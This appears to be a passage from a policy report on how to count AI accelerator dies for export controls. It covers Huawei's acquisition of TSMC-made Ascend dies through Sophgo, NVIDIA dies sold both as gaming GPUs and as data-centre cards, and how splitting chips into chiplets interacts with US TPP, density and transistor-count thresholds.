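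Press reports gave Heim's total without a calculation, but the value of the wafers allows a rough check. The 910B die has an area of 665.61 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies. About 73% would have to be usable to match Heim's total of 2.9 million.

That is plausible for TSMC's 7 nm process, but only with some salvage. At the 0.09 defects per cm² mentioned earlier, the Poisson model gives a yield of 55%, or 2.2 million dies without defects. The other 700,000 would have to be partly defective dies that Huawei could still use. CSIS says demand for Huawei's degraded chips is low. But Epoch AI lists published 16-bit speeds of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for different versions of the 910B, which suggests that Huawei sells some slower dies.

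Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure in early 2025 of more than two million dies, all of which Huawei had by then. Both figures could be right if the officials counted only perfect dies or chose a number they were sure of.

### From dies to processors

A 910B has one of these dies and a 910C has two, so two million dies are enough for one million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs worked after packaging. At that rate, two million dies would produce 750,000 working processors, and 500,000 good dies would be lost. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for both products.

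Patel and colleagues convert 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those processors contain exactly 2.9 million dies, so the conversion does not allow for packaging losses. The table shows how much these losses matter.

| Good dies | Used for | Processors before packaging losses | Working processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 910Cs only | 1,000,000 | 750,000 (75% yield) |
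| 2.9 million | 910Cs only | 1,450,000 | 1,090,000 (75% yield) |
| 2.9 million | 800,000 for 910Bs, the rest for 910Cs | 1,850,000 | 1,480,000 (80% yield) |

Headlines that confuse dies with processors can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more. News reports can also turn a minimum into a maximum. The officials' figure was "more than 2 million" dies, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says "as many as two million".

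Yearly figures for Ascend production are also confusing because they usually include processors with dies from SMIC. The US Commerce Department put 2025 production at 200,000 processors, while Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only processors made entirely within China.

Shipment estimates provide another check on the size of the stock. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If about 50,000 of the 2024 processors were also 910Cs, the two years' shipments contain about two million dies. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million good dies. A stock of 2.9 million would have been enough, but with a stock of two million, Huawei would have needed another 500,000 dies from SMIC.

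Either way, the stock should be nearly gone. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses the last of it in 2026.

### What could TSMC have noticed?

The die was large, at 666 mm², or 78% of the maximum exposure size. At the usual density of TSMC's 7 nm process, it would have about 60 billion transistors, more than the 50 billion in BIS's 2023 warning about products with high-bandwidth memory, although the actual count was probably lower. Even if another company added the memory, the layout must have included connections for it, and TSMC could have asked what they were for.

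The die was also fast enough to be a controlled chip. The 910B's usual speed of 320 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 5,120, above the 4,800 threshold. Even the slowest listed version has 6.7 TPP per square millimetre of die, above the limit of 5.92. Under the controls announced in October 2023, TSMC would have needed a US licence to make such a chip for any Chinese customer, not just Huawei. It seems likely that either the customer described a less powerful product or TSMC never received a reliable figure for the chip's speed. Neither company has published the description submitted with the order.

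TSMC was unusually well placed to spot the design because it had manufactured the original Ascend 910. The chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Software that looks for identical layouts would miss a redesigned die, but comparing individual blocks might reveal reused ones. TSMC would have needed a reason to run such a comparison, and possibly permission, since both layouts were customers' confidential files.

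The size of Sophgo's order was probably the easiest warning sign to see, and TSMC could have asked who was buying the dies. NVIDIA reportedly shipped about one million H20s to China in 2024. Sophgo, a designer of video-analysis chips, was ordering nearly three times as many large dies, though perhaps over a longer period.

Other facts made the order look ordinary. Sophgo was an existing customer, so it would not have triggered the warnings meant for new customers. Its link to Bitmain may have made large orders seem normal. Sending the dies to China was not suspicious in itself, because Sophgo is Chinese.

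Only the teardown tied the dies to Huawei. Before that, TSMC had reason to suspect that it was making a powerful AI chip for a Chinese company, which should have been enough to stop the order after October 2023. Working out that Huawei was behind the order would have been much harder. BIS's January 2025 presumption deals with the easier problem of spotting such a chip, since a foundry can apply it without knowing who the real customer is.

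### What the case means for a count

TSMC could have counted these dies accurately from its mask history and wafer maps, unless a contractor in China did the testing. But if TSMC had reported the dies by final user, it would have listed millions for Sophgo and none for Huawei.

If TSMC had recorded the die as a video chip, the worldwide total would also have been 2.9 million accelerator dies too low. At 5,120 TPP each, those dies equal more than 900,000 H100s in computing power before packaging losses, which is close to Heim's estimate of about one million.

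In its annual report for 2024, TSMC told investors that it could not guarantee where its chips would end up. That is fair when it comes to identifying the final user, but TSMC had the die's size and layout in its own files.

The approved list may not solve the problem either. CSIS warns that an approved designer could be tempted to pass dies on to Huawei. Without quarterly reports on these designers, BIS would be unlikely to notice if one was ordering far more dies than its business needed.

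Production records make it possible to correct a count afterwards. Once a teardown has identified a die, the foundry can look up every wafer printed with that mask set and reassign the whole total, including dies made years earlier. A count should therefore keep a separate total for each design, even when the customer seems trustworthy. But the correction can come only after someone outside Huawei obtains a finished processor, and in this case Huawei already had most of the dies by then.

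## How should a die sold as both a gaming GPU and a data-center accelerator be counted?

NVIDIA uses the same large die, the GB202, in gaming, workstation and data-center cards. It can do this because a GPU (graphics processing unit) draws images by doing thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI models need much the same calculations. Even a perfect count of GB202 dies therefore doesn't show how many became AI accelerators.

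The GB202 is nearly as large as each die in the B200. NVIDIA's paper on its gaming cards lists it at 750 mm², with 92.2 billion transistors and 192 streaming multiprocessors (SMs). *Nvidia Blackwell RTX deep dive* lists its predecessor, the AD102, at about 608 mm², with up to 144 SMs. TSMC makes both on its 5 nm-family lines.

The table lists the main products made from each die. The gaming and workstation figures come mostly from NVIDIA's gaming paper and its paper on workstation cards, and the rest come from its published specifications for individual cards.

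| Die | Product | Market | SMs in use | Memory | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB202 | RTX 5090 | Gaming | 170 | 32 GB | 6,704 |
| | RTX 5090D | Gaming, China | 170 | 32 GB | About 4,750 |
| | RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | Workstation | 188 | 96 GB | 7,023 |
| | RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | Workstation | 188 | 96 GB | 8,061 |
| | RTX PRO 6000 Server | Data center | 188 | 96 GB | About 8,000 |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 | Gaming | 128 | 24 GB | 5,285 |
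| | RTX 4090D | Gaming, China | 114 | 24 GB | About 4,700 |
| | RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 142 | 48 GB | 5,828 |
| | L40S | Data center | 142 | 48 GB | About 5,860 |

NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 on 4-bit numbers. That figure relies on skipping zeros (sparsity), which the US definition of TPP excludes. Without sparsity, the card performs 1,676 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704.

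The RTX PRO 6000 Workstation's TPP is only 20% higher than the RTX 5090's. The gap is much wider for the arithmetic that AI training commonly uses, which multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total at 32 bits. The workstation card performs 504 trillion of these operations per second and the gaming card 210 trillion, because NVIDIA halves this speed on its gaming cards. TPP doesn't reflect this difference, since the rules use the chip's highest result for any type of number.

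### When does a die get its market?

Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes the RTX 5090 as using the same die as the RTX PRO 6000, GB202, with a few more SMs disabled. Testing at wafer sort shows how many SMs work on each die. A die with 175 working SMs can become an RTX 5090 but not an RTX PRO 6000, which needs 188. A die with 190 can become either, and NVIDIA may well put it in a gaming card if those are selling better.

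The manufacturer normally disables surplus SMs by burning tiny fuses on the die. This is permanent, so if NVIDIA cuts a die from 188 SMs to 170, a buyer can't restore the other 18.

Memory is chosen later still. The B200 has its HBM inside the package, but the GB202 uses GDDR7, graphics memory that a board maker solders onto the circuit board around the chip. The same packaged die can therefore get 32 GB or 96 GB, depending on the board and NVIDIA's settings. The board maker also fits the cooler. The workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000 has its own fans, while the server version relies on the server's airflow.

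The last steps are in software. Firmware built into the card limits its clock speed and power. NVIDIA's licence for its gaming drivers also prohibits most use in data centers, but this only stops buyers who comply with it.

| Step | What it settles | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort | The most SMs the die can use | No |
| Burning fuses | Which SMs are switched on | Not in practice |
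| Board, memory and cooler | Memory size and where the card fits | Yes, with skilled work |
| Firmware | Clock speed and power | Sometimes |
| Driver licence | Where the buyer may use the card | A buyer can ignore it |

GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Some Chinese sellers offer RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount.

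NVIDIA also never fully locked the RTX 4090D's firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*, so Chinese users could raise the card's clock speed until it performed like an RTX 4090. A clock speed increase of about 2% would take its TPP past 4,800.

### The "designed or marketed for data centers" test

US export rules treat a gaming chip more leniently than a data-center chip of the same speed. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added this distinction in October 2023. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside the export-control entry for AI chips if its designer neither intended it for data centers nor advertised it for them.

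NVIDIA's RTX 5080 uses a smaller die, the GB203, and has a TPP of about 3,600. That is below 4,800, but the die is only 378 mm², so the chip has about 9.5 TPP per square millimetre. It would belong in 3A090.a if NVIDIA marketed it for data centers, but it is exempt because it is marketed for gaming. Even the cheaper RTX 5070 would be in 3A090.a if it were a data-center chip.

The test relies on the designer's intent and advertising rather than on physical criteria such as memory size or a fast connection to other chips, so the main evidence is the designer's own data sheets. This suits export licensing, because an exporter knows which product it is shipping, but the test is harder for a foundry to apply because the foundry makes the die before NVIDIA has chosen the product.

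Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more remain in 3A090.a, but the October 2023 rule created a notification route for them called Notified Advanced Computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires an exporter to China to notify the agency at least 25 days before shipping. The exporter must provide the chip's TPP, its TPP per square millimetre and documents showing how it was designed and marketed. The agency then confirms that the exporter can use the route or tells it to apply for a licence.

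In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) gave a separate name, Advanced Computing Authorized, to the part of the scheme that requires no notice. This part covers shipments to many countries that are not under a US arms embargo, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country.

The notification route works better for a company buying workstations than for a shop selling gaming cards. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security allows only one final recipient and one end user per notification, and distributors cannot be parties to it. Gaming cards usually pass through distributors to shops, which don't yet know who will buy the cards.

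### Export treatment of the RTX 4090 and its successors

The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) is 10% over the 4,800 limit, so it lost its exemption in October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* reported that the Commerce Department had listed products that needed an export licence for China even if they were not for data centers, and that the RTX 4090 seemed to be among them.

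NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090D, which has fewer SMs enabled than the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware reported that reviewers found it roughly 10% slower in AI work and 5% slower in games. The next-generation RTX 5090D keeps all 170 SMs of the RTX 5090 but has lower AI speed. A later version, released in August 2025, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB.

The RTX 5090 is still controlled. Its TPP and memory bandwidth (1,792 gigabytes per second, against a maximum of 6,500) are within the limits of the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 licensing policy for China. But the policy is about chips like the H200 and doesn't mention gaming cards, and its conditions, such as laboratory tests and checks on remote users, would be hard to apply to retail sales.

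Officials have also paid more attention to Chinese companies' purchases outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) explains that the May 2026 guidance on companies headquartered in China applies to all 3A090.a chips and products containing them. The RTX 5090 is in that category because of its TPP, although the FAQ answer doesn't name it.

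In the autumn of 2026 the American retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers to show identification and declare that they would not export the card. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says the policy follows federal advice on preventing diversion but doesn't appear to be a federal requirement. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes one case in which the customer was buying a complete PC with the card inside.

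### Are gaming cards good enough to count?

The best reason to leave them out is that they are poor substitutes for the accelerators that train the largest models. Training often takes around 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, an adjustable number in the model. An RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, could therefore hold about two billion parameters during training, before allowing for other data, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of memory and can exchange data with neighbouring GPUs about seven times as fast as an RTX 5090. It also has about twice the TPP per watt, which matters in a data center with limited power.

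Another reason not to count every gaming card is that most go to ordinary people who play games or edit video, and nobody could realistically inspect all their homes. If an agreement capped AI chips and included every gaming card, much of the cap would go to computers that never run a large AI model for anyone but their owner.

But people can pool these cards for some AI work. Eight RTX 5090s in one server have 256 GB of memory between them, enough to run a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters. Slow connections matter even less if each card runs its own copy of a small model. Services such as RunPod and Vast.ai already rent out RTX 4090s and 5090s by the hour.

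A US criminal case, still unproven, also suggests demand for gaming cards in servers. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme*, reports that prosecutors accuse a California technology executive of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million of NVIDIA servers to China, and that the case names the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090.

Slow connections are also a weak reason to exclude only the gaming cards, because two cards that NVIDIA sells for data centers, the RTX PRO 6000 Server and the L40S, also lack its fast link between GPUs. These cards differ from the gaming versions mainly in having more memory and faster training arithmetic. A gaming card should therefore count for less than a data-center card with the same die, but for more than zero.

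### Four ways to count a million dies

Suppose TSMC makes a million sellable GB202 dies in a year, and NVIDIA puts 200,000 in RTX PRO 6000 Server cards and 800,000 in RTX 5090s. These numbers are invented and, for now, leave out workstation cards.

| Counting rule | Result | Information needed from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Count every die | 1,000,000 dies | None |
| Count none | 0 dies | None |
| Use the designer's sales split | 200,000 dies | Sales of each product |
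| Weight by computing power | 6.96 billion TPP, equal to about 440,000 H200s | Speed and, ideally, sales of each product |

Counting every die is the easiest rule to check and the hardest to evade, because it doesn't matter which market a die is sold into. But it gives these dies too much weight relative to larger accelerators. A million B200 dies would make 500,000 B200s with a total of 18 billion TPP, 2.6 times the total for the million GB202 dies. Under a cap on the number of dies, the two batches would count the same. NVIDIA would then have a reason to cut gaming production and make more accelerators, which is presumably the opposite of the cap's purpose.

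Counting none of these dies protects gamers but creates a loophole. NVIDIA could put all million dies in server cards, and the count would stay at zero while the equivalent of about 500,000 H200s went to data centers. Inspectors could limit this by dropping the exemption for any die that also appears in a data-center product, but the GB202 already appears in one, so it would lose the exemption.

The sales split comes closest to the usual meaning of "AI accelerator", but its accuracy depends on NVIDIA's figures and on how buyers use the cards. If buyers moved 5% of the gaming cards into AI servers, the number of dies doing AI work would rise by a fifth, from the official 200,000 to 240,000.

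The split also requires deciding whether to count workstation cards as data-center products. If 100,000 of the 800,000 dies went into RTX PRO 6000 Workstation cards instead of gaming cards, the data-center total would still be 200,000. But those cards have the same die, SM count and memory as the server version, so an inspector could reasonably argue that the total should be 300,000.

Weighting by TPP relies least on an accurate sales split. Even if TSMC knew only the speeds of the two products, it could calculate that the million dies provide between 6.7 billion TPP (if all become RTX 5090s) and 8 billion TPP (if all become server cards), equivalent to about 424,000 to 506,000 H200s. With the same information, the count under the sales-split rule could be anywhere from zero to a million dies.

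TPP overstates the capability of gaming cards. If the inspector used the speed for training arithmetic instead, each RTX 5090 would count for half as much, and the total would fall from about 440,000 H200s to 271,000. The split between server and gaming cards would then matter more, because a server card would count for more than twice as much as a gaming card. Neither calculation accounts for memory size.

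The best rule depends on the purpose. For an agreement on total computing power, weighting dies by TPP seems best, with gaming dies listed separately so governments can decide how much to discount them. To check a limit on data-center products, an inspector needs to know how sales split between gaming and data-center products, and the full count of a million is a useful upper bound on the data-center share. Leaving the dies out is hard to justify for the GB202 or AD102, though it might be reasonable for much smaller gaming dies.

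### What the foundry knows

TSMC can count GB202 wafers from its mask records and, if it has the wafer maps, good dies from those. It can't tell from either which dies will become gaming cards. HBM records don't help, because no GB202 product uses HBM. If TSMC delivers whole wafers, NVIDIA's contractors may carry out every step that distinguishes an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000.

TSMC doesn't get this information from the Foundry Due Diligence rule either. The GB202 has far too many transistors to qualify for the packaging exemptions, so TSMC has to rely on NVIDIA's description of the chip.

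Wafer maps can still set an upper limit on part of the split. If only 300,000 of the million dies have at least 188 working SMs, NVIDIA can't have made more than 300,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards of all kinds from them. The maps can't set a minimum, because NVIDIA can sell even its best dies as gaming cards. They also can't rule out a data-center card with fewer SMs. NVIDIA already sells the RTX PRO 5000, a 48 GB workstation card that uses the GB202 with more SMs switched off, and it could sell a server version without ordering new masks.

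## Can splitting an accelerator into chiplets escape a die-level threshold?

A chiplet accelerator contains several dies, so if a limit applied to each die separately, a designer could often stay under it by splitting the design into smaller dies and joining them in the package. US rules mostly avoid this problem by applying to the finished package, but the foundry then needs to know what the package will contain.

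### Why designers split chips anyway

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) in one exposure. A larger design normally has to be split, though Cerebras, an American chip designer, avoids this by having TSMC print wiring across the gaps between exposures, and sells almost the whole wafer as one chip. The newest extreme-ultraviolet machines print finer lines but cover only half the area (429 mm²), so designs that use them may have to be split at a smaller size.

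Smaller dies also yield better. At 0.1 defects per cm², about 45% of 800 mm² dies have no defects, compared with 89% of 115 mm² dies.

Designers can also reuse small dies. AMD's MI300X accelerator has eight compute dies, while its MI300A has six of the same dies and three CPU dies from AMD's server processors. Both use the same I/O dies, which handle memory and connections to other chips. AMD has the I/O dies made on an older, cheaper process because those circuits gain little from a newer one.

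AMD's MI325X uses the same silicon as the MI300X but has more memory. TSMC makes its eight compute dies, about 115 mm² each, on a 5 nm-family process. They sit on four I/O dies, about 370 mm² each, made on a 7 nm-family process. The package has 153 billion transistors, not counting the memory. AMD's newer MI355X also has eight compute dies but only two I/O dies, and has 185 billion transistors in total.

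NVIDIA splits its chips much less. The B200 has two dies of about 800 mm², each with 104 billion transistors, for a total of 208 billion. Rubin also has two compute dies, and NVIDIA gives Rubin's total as 336 billion transistors.

### What a limit on each die would miss

If a rule allowed any die with fewer than 30 billion transistors, a designer could order four dies of 25 billion each and combine them in one package. That package would have 100 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in an H100. If it had as much computing power per transistor as the B200, its TPP would be about 17,000, slightly more than an H200's.

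The dies would not have to be unusually small. TSMC's 5 nm process fits about 138 million transistors on a square millimetre, so a die with 25 billion transistors would cover about 180 mm², considerably larger than AMD's compute dies.

Three accelerators show how much the effect of a per-die limit would depend on the designer's layout. Intel has discontinued the third, the Data Center GPU Max 1550 (Ponte Vecchio). The transistor figures are estimates based on each die's area and process density.

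| Accelerator | Compute dies | Area of each | Transistors in each | TPP of each | TPP of the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 2 | 800 mm² | 110 billion | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 115 mm² | 16 billion | 2,600 | 20,900 |
| Intel Max 1550 | 16 | 41 mm² | 6 billion | 840 | 13,400 |

Only the B200 would exceed a limit of 30 billion transistors per compute die. It is also the only one that would exceed a limit of 4,800 TPP per die, although the Intel package as a whole has nearly three times that much. None of these companies chose its layout to avoid a threshold, but a designer who wanted to avoid one could copy a proven layout.

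### How US rules measure computing power

US rules add up the computing power of everything on the chip, and the control list treats several dies in one package as a single integrated circuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add calculations per second, in trillions. Each calculation counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied.

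The rules also use performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 20,900. Its compute and I/O dies total about 2,400 mm², which gives a performance density of 8.7, so the MI325X meets both conditions.

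The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a performance density test to its chip export controls in October 2023. The original 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a high computing speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator with the link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. BIS said the density test was meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining a larger number of smaller data-center chips.

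The test works because splitting a design barely changes its density. An 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 16,000 has a density of 20. If the designer splits it into four separately packaged chips, each has a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 200 mm². All four are below a TPP of 4,800, but their density is still 20, so they remain in 3A090.a.

A designer can still get under the limits by splitting further. Eleven separate chips with a TPP of 1,455 each would provide the same total of 16,000, and none would reach the 1,600 at which the density test begins. A buyer could mount them on one circuit board. The related entry for computers and circuit boards, 4A090, would not cover that board because it applies only to those containing a controlled chip. The main obstacle is that connections between packages are slow and use a lot of power.

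A designer could also lower the density by adding silicon that does little computing. For example, a 150 mm² die with a TPP of 4,700 has a density of 31. Adding 650 mm² of simple 16 nm logic to the package would lower the density to 5.88, just under the limit. The chip would move from 3A090.a to 3A090.b, a lower tier that still requires a licence for China but allows data-center chips to use the notification route. NVIDIA did something related with the H20, whose die was the same size as the H100's but ran much slower. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it just below even 3A090.b, until the US government restricted it separately in 2025.

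### Adding up the transistors in a package

The transistor count that the Foundry Due Diligence rule accepts in some cases also covers the whole package. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it the "aggregated approximated transistor count":

Package count = sum over dies of (transistor density of the node × area of the die)

The density is the process's maximum, and the sum includes every advanced logic die in the package.

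The four-die package counts as 4 × 181 mm² × 138 million transistors per mm², or about 100 billion transistors. That is far over the 30-billion limit, even though each die is under it. If the dies come from different processes, each die's area is multiplied by the density of its own process. Two 100 mm² dies at 5 nm and one 150 mm² die at 7 nm would count as 27.6 billion plus 13.5 billion, or about 41 billion.

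The result can be much too high for chips with large I/O dies. TSMC's 6 nm process, which AMD uses for its I/O dies, fits roughly 106 million transistors on a square millimetre, so each of the MI325X's I/O dies counts as 39 billion transistors. The whole package counts as about 284 billion, nearly twice its real total. The overcount makes no difference for the MI325X, but it could push an ordinary networking chip over the limit unless the foundry or OSAT estimates the transistor count from the layout file.

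Memory dies don't count because they are not logic. The base dies under the newest HBM stacks are harder to classify because some are logic dies made on advanced processes. The definition seems to include those if read literally.

The regulation also contains a mistake. In one paragraph, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells foundries to presume that a chip is controlled if its package is *below* 30 billion transistors. BIS clearly meant "exceeding", the word it uses in its explanation of the rule, but it reprinted the same wording in a February 2025 correction to the rule.

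### When the foundry can't see the package

Calculating the sum requires knowing how many dies will go into the package. If TSMC ships its dies to another company for packaging, the same 25-billion-transistor die could go into a product with one die or one with four.

The rule's presumption that a die is a controlled AI chip also covers chiplets. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the presumption mainly affects foundries sending chips to a designer or an OSAT, which is when the number of dies per package is easiest to hide. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry can't overcome the presumption with its own count of one die and needs an approved OSAT's statement about the finished package.

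This closes the loophole but makes the result depend on the honesty of the packaging company (OSAT). BIS said a foundry and an OSAT can verify the transistor count by communicating with each other. The foundry can calculate the count for each die, but it must rely on the OSAT to report how many dies go in each package. An OSAT could put one die in each package in the first batch, as promised, and later put four in each package for the same customer.

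The foundry could look for physical clues that a die is meant to be connected to others. Fast links between dies need metal contacts that are often 25 to 55 micrometres apart, while the contacts on an ordinary package are usually more than 100 micrometres apart. The layout also has to include circuits for these links, generally along the edges of the die. A die with such links on two or more sides was probably designed to sit beside other dies. The links don't show how many other dies there will be, but they give the foundry a reason to ask the customer for that number.

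Somebody could also compare the number of dies entering the packaging plant with the number of packages leaving it. If TSMC ships 100,000 good dies and the OSAT delivers 96,000 packages, each package probably holds one die. If the OSAT delivers 24,000, either most packages failed or each holds four dies. X-ray images of a few packages could settle this by showing how many dies are inside.

Even an honest statement covers only the package. Two packages with 29 billion transistors each can pass and then go onto the same circuit board. The dies in that product would total 58 billion transistors, even though neither the foundry nor the OSAT had said anything false.

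### The November 2026 amendment

The November 2026 amendment stopped designers in the listed countries, or whose ultimate parent is there, from relying on a transistor count, but it didn't change how to calculate one. 이형두 reported in a newspaper that the amendment was aimed at Chinese-owned front companies that split AI chips into pieces below the limit, though this account of its purpose is not a quotation from BIS.

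If every OSAT reported correctly, the 2025 rule would already have caught pieces that ended up in one package. The amendment therefore helps mainly when an OSAT is deceived or dishonest, or when somebody joins the pieces after packaging. It doesn't stop a designer outside the listed countries from using the same trick. For example, a small German company that is neither approved nor authorized can still use an approved OSAT's count. BIS presumably considers that risk acceptable, but a Chinese investor could try to hide its ownership of a German company just as it could in Singapore.

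### What splitting costs

Connections within a die are short and plentiful. If a designer splits the die in two, sending data between the halves takes extra circuits, energy and time.

The B200's two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. A B200 exchanges only 1.8 terabytes per second with other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between packages. UCIe, an industry standard for links between chiplets, aims for about 0.25 picojoules per bit in advanced packages. Even at twice that figure, 10 terabytes per second would take 40 watts, or 4% of the B200's 1,000 watts. Sending the same data across a circuit board at a typical 5 picojoules per bit would take 400 watts, so it matters a lot whether the pieces end up in one package.

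The extra link area and packaging losses from splitting further can be estimated roughly. Suppose a square 800 mm² die at 5 nm, with the same TPP as one B200 die, is cut into equal pieces. Two dies need one cut across the whole square, four need two, sixteen need six and sixty-four need fourteen. Each cut is assumed to carry 10 terabytes per second, like the boundary in the B200. Under the UCIe standard, one square millimetre of link circuits can carry up to about 1.35 terabytes per second, and each cut needs these circuits on both sides. Each die is also assumed to have a 99% chance of a good connection to the package, as in the emissions model mentioned earlier.

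| Dies | Area of each | Transistors in each | TPP of each | Extra area for links | Link power at full speed | Packages with no bad connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 110 billion | 18,000 | None | None | 99% |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 55 billion | 9,000 | 2% | 40 W | 98% |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 28 billion | 4,500 | 4% | 80 W | 96% |
| 16 | 50 mm² | 7 billion | 1,125 | 11% | 240 W | 85% |
| 64 | 12.5 mm² | 1.7 billion | 281 | 26% | 560 W | 53% |

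Splitting the accelerator into four dies would be enough to get under a limit of 30 billion transistors per die. It would add little to the cost and could even reduce it. At 0.1 defects per cm², 82% of the 200 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of the 800 mm² dies. AMD's engineers estimated that the four dies in its first EPYC server processor took up about 10% more silicon than a single large die would have, but cost about 40% less to make. The 10% figure also suggests that the area figures in the table are too low, since they leave out some of the circuits that control the links.

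Getting every die below 1,600 TPP would be harder because the designer would need at least twelve dies. In a four-by-four layout, the links between dies would use up to 240 watts, on top of the 500 or so that the chip might otherwise use. One package in seven would have a bad connection. A limit on computing power per die would therefore be more expensive to evade than a limit on transistors, though Intel did sell an accelerator with sixteen compute dies.

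Delay also grows. Data going from one corner of a four-by-four grid to the opposite corner has to cross six boundaries, compared with fourteen in an eight-by-eight grid. NVIDIA's 2019 research chip, Simba, joined 36 dies of only 6 mm² each. It could run image-recognition models, but using more of the dies slowed some parts of a model because the dies spent too long exchanging data.

How finely a designer can split an accelerator depends on the workload and the packaging. AMD makes 115 mm² dies practical by stacking them on larger I/O dies, so much of the data travels a very short distance vertically. Even so, it reduced the number of I/O dies from four to two in the MI355X, partly to save the power used to move data between them. Splitting a large accelerator into four to eight compute dies seems to reduce performance only slightly, and sixteen dies are possible with a noticeable penalty.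 With sixty-four, the links in this example would need more power than the computing. Better packaging will probably make higher die counts practical.

### Which unit is hardest to distort?

Counting dies gives very different results for similar amounts of computing power. At one extreme, Cerebras's WSE-3 covers about 46,000 mm² and has four trillion transistors, but it counts as one die.

| Unit | H200 | B200 | MI325X |
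|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 nm-family silicon | 814 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 920 mm² |
| 7 nm-family silicon | None | None | 1,480 mm² |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 153 billion |
| TPP | 15,800 | 36,000 | 20,900 |
| TPP per compute die | 15,800 | 18,000 | 2,600 |
| TPP per mm² of 5 nm-family silicon | 19 | 23 | 23 |

Silicon area at a given node tracks TPP surprisingly well. TPP per compute die differs by a factor of seven across these three products, but TPP per square millimetre of 5 nm silicon differs by only about 20%. A foundry can calculate the area from its own records without knowing how many dies will share a package. Splitting a design hardly changes the total area, and any extra area for links would increase it slightly, so a designer would gain nothing by splitting.

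However, area can't be compared directly across nodes or generations. NVIDIA's A100, an older 7 nm accelerator, has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm², or about 6 per square millimetre. The 5 nm H200 has more than three times as much per square millimetre, but 5 nm fits only about 50% more transistors in the same space, so the rest of the improvement came from the design. An inspector would need to list area separately for each node and update the conversion to TPP for each new generation. Area also doesn't distinguish an accelerator from a phone chip, so the inspector has to know which designs to include.

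Counting transistors reduces the differences between nodes, but it requires either the designer's figure or the rough calculation in the US rule. That calculation multiplies area by a constant for each node, so it adds little to a table of area by node. A true count can also mislead, because some transistors do no AI computing. The MI325X, which has many of these in its I/O dies, has almost twice as many transistors as an H200 but only about a third more TPP.

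TPP per package comes closest to what governments want to limit, and they already use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set the limit for its more lenient China licensing policy at a TPP of 21,000, just above the MI325X. The November 2026 rule also adds up TPP across a data center. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another listed country. That is about 330 B200s or 760 H200s. Data centers networked to work as one count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. But the licence requirement covers only chips that are already controlled individually, so exporters could still ship chips with a TPP below 1,600 to such a data center.

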